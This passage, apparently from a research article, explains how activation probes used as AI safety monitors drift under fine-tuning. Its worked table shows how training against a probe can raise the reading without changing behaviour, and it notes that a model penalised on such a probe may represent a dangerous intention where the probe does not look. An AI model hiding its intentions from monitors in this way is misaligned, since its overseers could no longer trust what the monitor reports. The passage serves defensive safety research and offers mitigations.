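A probe can become less accurate when developers train the model further, even if nobody is trying to fool it. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, rotated the axes for moral content by about 40 degrees, and later training hardly moved them. Heidari and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-3 for the vector that separates tests from real use. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after fine-tuning was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, but it was at least 0.998 between later stages. Refitting a probe after fine-tuning may therefore matter more than refitting it after each later stage.

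Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that a harm reading can survive fine-tuning. Training that changed which requests models refused had little effect on how the models represented harm. But that training targeted the models' replies and did not optimize against the harm reading itself.

Training a model to satisfy the monitor would create that pressure. Suppose that a probe reads the first number in an activation as the importance of a safety warning, and that later layers use the second number to choose an action. At first, the activation for the warning is (2, 2). If the developers reward high readings, training can succeed in two ways:

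| | Activation | Probe's reading | Number the later layers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| The warning counts for more | (9, 9) | 9 | 9 |
| Only the reading changes | (9, 2) | 9 | 2 |

The reward is the same in the last two rows, so it doesn't favour the outcome that the developers want. Punishing a model for a high reading on a probe for dangerous intentions has the same flaw, because the model may learn to represent the intention somewhere the probe doesn't measure. The model needn't plan this, because training strengthens whatever changes improve the score, and changing one reading may be easier than changing how the model makes decisions.

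Mishra and colleagues did not study activations trained to evade monitors, and Karne's rewordings did not involve such training, so the weaknesses they found appeared without this extra pressure.

Developers can reduce the risk by never using the monitor's readings as a reward. They can also avoid using the readings to choose between versions of a model, since that creates a weaker form of the same pressure. Another safeguard is to check the readings against behaviour. In the last row of the table, the probe's reading rose from 2 to 9 after the training, but adding or removing the warning changes the agent's actions no more than it did before.
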